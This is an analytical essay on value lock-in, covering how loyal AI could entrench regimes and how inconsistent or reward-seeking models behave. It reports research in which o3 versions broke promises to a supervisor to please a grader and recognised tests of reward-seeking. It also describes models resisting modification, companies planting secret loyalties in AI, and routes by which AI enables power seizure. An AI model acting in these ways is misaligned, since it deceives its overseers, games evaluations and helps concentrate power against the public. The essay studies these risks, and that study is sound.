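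### Power and competition

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. His main complaint was that MacAskill had mixed up two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and suppress every departure from them. Or, in a stable universe, competition among many parties might make the fittest values the most common, without anyone being in charge.

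A takeover of this kind needs something close to a coherent agent, because the power has to keep its own values fixed as well as everyone else's. Hanson doubts that a long life would be enough to keep values fixed, since firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan and their values still often change greatly. Rome and the communist parties fit this pattern, though the abbeys fit it less well.

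Competition can spread a rule without a coherent agent, and Europe's succession rules may be an example. States that always used primogeniture were more likely to survive until 1800 than states that never did. If the rule itself helped them survive, which is uncertain, competition made primogeniture more common without any king or noble aiming for that.

The later history of those monarchies shows why Hanson specifies a stable universe. Since 1800, most European monarchs have lost their thrones or their power. The fittest arrangement under one set of conditions may do badly under the next, so competition can produce lasting lock-in only if conditions stop changing or the winners can keep them from changing. Competition may also favour coherent agents, in which case a process that began without them could end with them in control.

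MacAskill worries that competition will not select good values. A culture can spread by conquest, by attracting immigrants, by coping better with new environments or by having more children, and none of these makes it morally better. He would limit competition between values, accepting that this means locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson thinks this is dangerous, because a body strong enough to regulate competition could lock in values much faster than competition would.

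China's history partly supports Hanson, because Confucianism became the official teaching only after a unified empire had replaced the competing states. But the empire's power fixed the Confucian texts more firmly than it fixed people's beliefs.

### Which conclusions the record supports

People who cite this history may mean that incoherence does not prevent lock-in, that coherence is not necessary for it, that incoherent agents tend towards it, or that coherence makes it stronger.

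The history best supports the claim that incoherence does not prevent lock-in, at least if a few centuries of entrenchment is a fair proxy for lock-in. This claim requires only that people with inconsistent or conflicting aims were in charge while an arrangement lasted, even if a coherent rule or a shared aim on one subject preserved it. Even the abbeys support it, since monks who agreed about the Rule could disagree about much else.

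To show that lock-in doesn't need a coherent agent, an example must also have no such agent behind it. The Chinese examinations are the best historical example, and the deadlocked committee shows that the mechanism is possible in principle. Together they make a good case that rules and offices can be locked in for centuries without a coherent agent. There is little support for the same claim about values. For periods of a million years, the claim rests on theory, mostly Hanson's point about competition.

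These cases don't show that incoherent agents tend towards lock-in. Historians remember these arrangements because they lasted, while only about one constitution in five reaches the age of 50. The effect of disagreement also depends on the procedure for changing a rule. Disagreement can freeze a rule when every party has a veto, but England's official religion changed with almost every Tudor succession because each new monarch could reverse the last one's policy.

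Coherence probably makes lock-in stronger, though the evidence is indirect. The arrangements in the table with the steadiest support are the oldest, but there are only five of them, I chose them because they lasted long, and three still exist. Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes weakened as their leaders' unity faded, although unity among leaders is not quite the same as coherence.

Constitutions that are easy to amend have tended to last longer, which seems to count against the idea that coherence helps arrangements last. But an agent can hold firmly to one aim and be flexible about everything else, much as Benedict insisted on the Rule but left many details to the abbot. Consistency on one narrow matter may therefore help more than consistency on everything. Sohl-Dickstein's proposed comparison of institutions by age and coherence could begin to test this, particularly if it measured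 coherence on the matter that lasted separately from overall coherence.

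## What would AI change for human institutions that want to last?

Monks, examiners and soldiers kept arrangements going, but they also grew old, changed their minds and sometimes refused orders. An institution that gave their work to AI would no longer depend on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the main causes of past instability in states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion.

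### Four causes of instability

The Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreigners, but AI does little to create one. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's powers agree to form one, although they suggest that rivals might agree more easily if they could jointly design an AI to enforce the deal.

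MacAskill thinks that one country or alliance may well come to dominate, because even a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. He also describes a world in which several powers last because defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Castles and trenches once gave defenders that advantage, but attackers found ways to overcome it. Of the four causes, AI seems least certain to remove foreign intervention.

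The case is much stronger for ageing and death. Software doesn't age, and if copies run in many places, no single accident or assassin can destroy them all. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could fight each other. Death may also matter less than it seems, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. This does not answer Caplan's point that successors soften a regime's policies.

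New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. This pressure on values would end if society had invented everything important, but nobody knows when that might happen. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant group with unlimited loyal AI could stay in power despite new inventions well before then, because no invention would help a weak rival enough to threaten it. The group could also ban research. Both strategies assume that it has already dealt with its foreign rivals.

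Rebellions succeed either because the army and police join them or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat loyal forces. Loyal automated forces would not defect or stand aside, and enough surveillance and military strength would prevent rebels from winning by force. In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, so an AI that watched one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and another decade at those rates would reduce the yearly cost to between $292 and $14,600. A government might not need to watch everyone so closely if it kept control of weapons that could threaten it. This part of the argument is strong if people can make AI reliably loyal, but otherwise it fails.

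Over a million years, natural disasters matter too. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that the natural risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse is about 1 in 10,000 a century. If that risk never changed, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even with no wars or revolutions. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun. An institution run by AI could have a better chance of lasting because its computers can run on nuclear power.

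### Power without supporters

AI could entrench a ruler long before anyone tried to make a government last a million years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could make non-democratic regimes more stable. Royal successions and constitutions held because nobles, judges and soldiers expected each other to uphold them. A ruler with an automated army could rule without the support of such people.

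80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With enough capable AI, a small group could carry out a project of that size without persuading so many people to take part. The article describes several ways such a group might seize a government. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally. A company could give its AI systems a secret loyalty, which those systems would then build into later ones. Hackers could take over many military systems at once.

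A group might also become so rich that it could bypass the government, or control so much of what people read that people couldn't organise against it. But rival companies may catch up, competition may give everyone access to good AI, and most people with power have reason to resist, since they would lose if one group took everything. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, so the argument rests on how AI might change the conditions for a coup, not on similar past cases.

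Systems already in use provide some evidence. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six of them, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that the same features enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. Police gained access to administrative data, users ignored the rules for human oversight, and some systems encoded traits that identified vulnerable groups.

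Systems could become entrenched without central control. When many agencies and companies shared a system, each could leave responsibility to the others, which helped entrench it. We can't tell from six cases how common this is, especially since Sania and colleagues looked for surveillance and policing systems with plenty of public documentation. These systems still need people to run them, so they are weak evidence about what full automation would do.

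### Keeping values from drifting

An AI that governs for centuries has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. If its goals sat in a separate file, engineers could preserve them by storing many copies of the file. But its values could also be like human values, which are a mixture of habits, intuitions and rules of thumb, tangled up with everything else a person thinks. Finnveden and colleagues wrote mainly with this kind of AI in mind, so their argument does not assume a clean utility function.

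Part of their answer is ordinary error correction. Suppose each copy of a stored instruction has an independent 1% chance of containing an error. If a computer keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The same method works for AI systems whose values drift at random, because the rest would outvote the few that strayed. It doesn't work if the same experience changes them all. If some persuasive argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting every copy, adding copies can't reduce the risk below 1 in 1,000.

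The rest of their answer deals with such shared causes:

- The institution resets AI systems to a tested earlier version as often as their work allows.
- For a difficult decision, it starts up several copies of the original AI, explains the situation to each in a different way, and compares their judgments.
- Where a system needs long experience to do its job, less experienced copies supervise it and can block dangerous actions.
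- Testers put copies through simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Benedictine abbeys also relied on outside inspectors, but a visitor in 1500 had grown up in the same world as the abbot he inspected. An AI inspector could be a system preserved from the institution's founding. Simulated tests could still miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets something testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To catch it, testers would need to understand the system's internal workings, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure how well anyone will be able to do that.

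If some argument kept changing the AI's values, an institution that feared this could stop its systems from considering the argument, or halt philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that even values that would turn out to be incoherent on reflection could remain stable this way. An institution could therefore lock in a muddled set of values without making them coherent first. But it would have to work consistently to prevent change and, like the abbeys, would be coherent about what it was preserving. The example therefore supports the lock-in of incoherent values better than it supports lock-in without a coherent agent.

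Using AI to make an institution last depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of this. Aligning human-level AI would be enough, its values could differ slightly from its makers', and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. But the institution would first have to become dominant, perhaps in a race that leaves no time for slow methods. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in control, which would prevent people from locking in their own values but still leave them unable to change course.

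They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They admit they can't identify every possible source of drift, and they are less certain about this step than about storing information or defeating rebels.

### A constitution that can ask its authors

MacAskill describes a hypothetical dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the text and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal. It then builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, and reloads the original from time to time to check that working versions have kept their goals. This would be like asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce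 a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey it.

Such a judge might have prevented the kind of reinterpretation that wore away the Church's ban on usury. Suppose the bishops of 1139 had left one behind, and someone in the 16th century asked it about an investment insured against loss. The judge would first have to learn how insurance and international trade worked. A merchant would describe the contract as a partnership, a strict friar would call it a disguised loan, and the judge's answer might depend on which of them it heard first.

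Finnveden and colleagues would give several copies of the judge the facts in different orders to check whether the order affected the ruling. If the copies disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and avoid the question in future. That would keep the rule stable, but it would not show what the bishops would have wanted if they had understood modern trade.

The original authors may not have agreed on what their text meant. Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank. Perfect copies of both men would still disagree, and someone would have to decide how to settle the dispute. An AI judge would therefore be more useful for a text with one author, or for a procedure that its authors had agreed on. It could also protect a system of voting while letting voters change the laws, much as Norway kept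 its constitution while amending it hundreds of times.

A government would not need all this technology from the start. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who can secure power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If the periods keep doubling, they would pass a million years in the 17th. Their chance of getting that far would be about 1 in 6 if they had a 90% chance of success in each period, and about 1 in 131,000 if they had a 50% chance. Both figures assume that the yearly risk of losing power keeps falling by about half from one period to the next. The large studies of premodern states found no fall like that, so the improvement would have to come from AI.

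### Losing sight of mistakes

People who fear punishment hide what they think, and flattering advisers tell a ruler what he wants to hear. Some political scientists call this problem the dictator's dilemma (*The Dictator Dilemma*, 2023). Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that this is why some authoritarian governments run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems, since they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out.

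AI does not obviously solve a government's problem of identifying its opponents. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less useful information its AI's training data contains. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that prediction errors force a government to choose between missing opponents and punishing loyal citizens. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 5,000 plotters, and its AI detects 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 505,000 people, about 99% of them innocent.

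This objection applies strongly to a regime that still needs its citizens, because false arrests make enemies and hidden discontent can surface suddenly, as it did in Eastern Europe. It is weaker for a fully automated government, which could misjudge public opinion and still survive. MacAskill expects that a dictator could have future citizens designed to approve of the regime, and would then have little need to spy on them.

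Such a government could still be wrong about what is good, and nobody could correct it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would block changes that come from moral reflection as well as those most people would want to avoid. If inspectors treat every doubt about the founding principles as a fault, they will also remove systems that have noticed a real mistake.

Useful disagreement might also disappear without any repression. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a feedback loop in which people learn from an AI that has learned from them. They use "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and very hard to change. In the model, an AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes measurements and consults the AI, treating its answer as independent evidence. But the AI's answer already reflects what that user believed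 earlier, so the user counts the same evidence twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side shows how much confidence grows each time beliefs travel from the AI to the users and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the left side is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, so confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it. With both weights at 0.08, it is 0.64, and the group eventually finds the truth. The model leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources, all of which could break this feedback loop.

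Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents started with opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that could see all their views. On each of the four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. The agents had instructions to treat the authority as an expert and received no new evidence, so the result mostly shows that this feedback loop can push a group toward an extreme when trust in the AI is high.

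Their evidence from real people is mixed. They analysed about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should fall more quickly after a new version of the model replaces the old one. On their main measure, it did so after all three version changes they could test. But over the whole year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. The researchers don't know what caused the drops, and less variety in conversation doesn't show that any belief has become impossible to change.

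### Drift that nobody plans

People could also lose control of an institution even if every AI in it does what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need workers to pay taxes, soldiers and police to follow orders, and officials to apply the law. If AI did most of this work, a government would lose much of its practical reason to look after its citizens, even if elections continued.

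Competition would speed this up. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to one that didn't, and a country that refused to automate its army might fall behind its rivals. Some remedies could make things worse. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost their job, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

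AI could produce lock-in without a dictator or an AI with a single goal if competition keeps moving decisions away from people. The comparison with oil states supports only part of this claim, because their governments still need human soldiers and officials, and no known state has done without them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also form movements, fight over new technology and change its course. They may even react to abilities they expect AI to have before it has them, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and governments to use AI to stop unrest early. Much therefore depends on when people resist. A general strike or a mutiny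 could stop a government that relies on human labour, but it would do little to one that had already replaced its workers and soldiers.

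## Are inconsistent AI models like inconsistent people?

Kings and councils without a single goal kept some arrangements going for centuries. An AI model often behaves differently when it faces the same task twice. According to the reply from incoherence, such models have no single goal to protect and so will not lock anything in. Whether they could keep arrangements going for centuries if they replaced a government's officials depends partly on the way in which they are inconsistent.

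### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Suppose that three models each make three estimates of a quantity whose true value is 10:

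| Estimates | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 10, 13 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 9, 12, 15 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The first model makes the same mistake every time, while the second is right on average but unreliable. The third does some of both.

Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to multiple-choice answers and software tests. In the summer of 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also more scattered, although about as accurate, so the pattern can't be due only to harder questions taking longer.

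Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models were made larger, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to stay on course. Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal.

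Critics objected to that inference. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly argues that variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the consistent part is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, but it would hardly ever fail, and its incoherence score would be no reassurance about its goals. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. The critic also points out that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose as models got larger, and that a small model that can't follow a procedure lacks ability, which is different from having a bad goal.

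One of the researchers replied that some of these points were right. Their measure captures only whether errors agree across separate attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence".

The criticism matters even more for lock-in than for accidents, because random errors partly cancel over time while consistent ones add up. Suppose an AI judge makes a million rulings on an old rule, and each ruling shifts the rule's meaning slightly. Each shift has a random part, with a typical size of 1 in either direction, and a consistent part of only 0.01, always towards leniency. Variance then accounts for 99.99% of the error in any one ruling. After a million rulings, however, the random parts add up to about 1,000 and the consistent parts to 10,000. The Church's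 ban on usury faded in a similar way.

An institution could also remove much of the scatter by averaging. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If the third model in the table averaged six independent estimates, its variance would fall from 6 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 60% to 20%. A group of copies that pooled their judgments would therefore be more consistent than any one copy, including in the mistakes they share. Averaging is less useful for actions that can't be undone, since the model gets only one attempt.

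### Are models' preferences consistent?

Mistakes on science questions are a poor guide to what a model would try to preserve. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested how well a single utility function could describe the choices. The fit was better for more capable models, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found much higher rates in people, but they used a different test and different kinds of choice.

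This is limited evidence against the idea that models' values are simply a jumble. A model that must pick one of two outcomes can't show that its preferences are incomplete. A person forced to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also have to name one. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when working on a task with tools and instructions.

Context can make a model look inconsistent even when one rule explains its behaviour, as with the academic who visited three different places but always took the shortest walk. To tell whether a model is really inconsistent, researchers have to change one of its beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

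### What training selects for

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing a language model as a set of patterns of computation that are active in particular contexts and gain or lose influence as training selects among them. This description is useful for thinking about context-dependent values because it leads us to ask which patterns training will strengthen.

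In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common. Suppose that 20 answers in 100 flatter the user and get an average reward of 0.6, while the other 80 average 0.4. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, flattery would rise from 20% to about 27% in one round, even if nobody wanted it to. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this kind of reasoning on small language models with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread. The equation predicted the results closely. Traits became more common when they were associated with high reward and less common when they were associated with low reward, and a trait that no answer showed at the start could not spread.

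Reinforcement learning can also turn a model's hesitation into a habit. In the small games of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a familiar action usually worked, but the evidence sometimes favoured switching to another. Before reinforcement learning, the models mixed the two actions, much as the texts they had learned from did. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in those texts, 9 of 10 runs in one set-up learned to make it, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible play. When the switch was rarer, training strengthened the familiar habit and the models played worse than before. The models became more decisive in both cases, so their greater consistency didn't show that they had learned the right thing.

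Many researchers worry most that a model will aim to please its grader. Such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two aims by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another learned the reverse.

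Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a coding task that tempted them to break the promise. The table shows how often they did:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its word in one setting and broke it in another. Much of the difference came from what it believed the grader wanted, and it was more consistent about that than the early version was, though someone who saw it behave both ways might conclude that it had no stable attitude to honesty.

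The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. The grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others. They also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat for reward. On one feature of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

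It is unclear how widely this applies. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project on a different model doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has this effect.

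Variety in training may be part of the explanation. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a training run has 10,000 rounds, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 rounds if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards may help with every task, so a model can practise it in all 10,000 rounds however many kinds there are.

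The toy model assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do. It also assumes that progress made without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it, an assumption its creator considers unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training might therefore make a model's skills more general without making its aims more general. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help test arguments like these.

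Even a fully consistent reward-seeker might have no interest in lock-in. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic version as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode (the task it is doing now). It would have no reason to care who governs in a hundred years. But Redwood Research thinks related motives are at least about as plausible, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model might please its grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. A model with that motive would have reason to resist change for much longer.

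Models that follow their graders resemble the candidates in China's civil service exams who learned Zhu Xi's commentaries because examiners used them to mark answers. Successful candidates then became examiners. If models graded later models, a standard could persist in the same way, even if no model had a long-term goal.

One experiment suggests that the standard might instead drift. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times, letting it choose the reward for each of its own answers. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting personas ranged from a Party loyalist to a lover of the universe. In another run, the model learned to praise its own answer as a "full Band 10/10". The models were largely self-consistent. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model grading itself is an extreme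 case, but the experiment shows that a model can become consistent about something nobody chose.

### How models differ from the people who ran institutions

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not age, so an institution could in principle run the same model for centuries. At present, developers replace models much faster than kingdoms replaced kings. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, and a year later Højmark and colleagues were already citing tests of Claude Fable 5. By comparison, European kings under primogeniture reigned for more than 21 years on average. A model's potential lifespan therefore helps entrenchment only if someone chooses to keep using an old model.

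Exact copying helps more directly. A Benedictine abbey takes more than four years to admit a monk for life, and it may still misjudge him. A copy of a model has the original's dispositions from the start. But it also has the original's sensitivity to context, so two copies with different instructions may pursue opposite policies. Copying preserves how a model responds to situations, so its policy will stay the same only if the situations do.

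Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so they can't correct one another as people with different backgrounds can. Research reviewed by Hägele and colleagues suggests that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow larger and more capable. If so, using several models would help less than it seems. Shared mistakes protect an arrangement from ordinary disagreement, including disagreement that would have exposed an error.

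It could also make the arrangement collapse all at once. In Kuran's example, people needed to see different numbers of protesters before they joined. Suppose instead that one person protests and the other nine are identical. If each needs to see two protesters, nobody joins, but if each needs only one, everybody does. An army of identical copies would have a similar weakness, because an argument or a hacked instruction that turned one copy might turn them all.

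People often defended an arrangement whose original purpose they didn't share because they had a stake in an office or a family, as Charles VI's disinherited son did. An AI model has no children or land, and nothing obvious to gain from staying in its post, so this source of entrenchment is weaker. The model also has fewer reasons to plot against a ruler. But the companies that sell a model and the officials who rely on it do have stakes, and they may defend the system even if the model would accept being switched off. A model would also have a stake of its own if it needed to keep its position to achieve some other aim.

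Differences in memory can help or hinder entrenchment. By default, many models begin each session from the same weights and carry over information from earlier sessions only through notes that their software saves. French nobles could rely on the succession rule because they all remembered how earlier kings had inherited. Shared expectations would be harder to build among models without such a history. But a model that starts afresh each session also can't drift gradually, as a person can over a career, unless its notes or training change. It can also read its instructions at the start of every session, while monks following the Rule heard all of it three times a year.

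Developers can also retrain or replace a model, which nobody could do to a king without deposing him. This is the strongest reason to doubt that current models could entrench anything by themselves. The power to retrain offers less protection against the developers, who could use it to keep a model loyal to them.

Retraining may also fail without anyone noticing. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn only that this grader penalises this kind of lie. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they expected the testers to reward. A model could therefore behave better in every test and still have the same underlying aim. Whether retraining can prevent lock-in depends on what it changes in the model, as well as on who controls it.

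### Do groups of AI agents form lasting norms?

Many of the arrangements that outlasted people's changing aims depended on members of a group expecting each other to follow a rule. AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, can form simple conventions of this kind. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents and rewarded both if they chose the same name for something. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, but whole populations settled on a single name. A small group of agents that always used a different name could then get the rest to switch to it. The agreed name was a focal point, like the king's eldest son, but nobody's power or income depended on it.

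Cheating might also spread between agents if some copied a teammate that cheated, but that wouldn't be enough to make it an institution. The nobles kept backing the eldest son because departing from the rule could lead to war, whereas a cheating agent may just be taking an easy way to a high score. To show that cheating had become a self-enforcing norm, researchers would need to find that agents lost something by refusing to cheat while the others continued.

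The naming experiment shows how a convention can form and change, but it doesn't show that one can last for generations. The Benedictine Rule outlasted every monk who had known its author, and then generation after generation of their successors. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a norm that survived the replacement of every agent in the group, including a change to a newly trained model. Replacing the agents with exact copies would be a much easier test, because the copies would start with the same dispositions.

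A norm might survive such a change through written records. New agents could read the old agents' notes, and developers could train later models on text written by earlier ones. The monks who reopened Metten similarly relied on surviving copies of the Rule.
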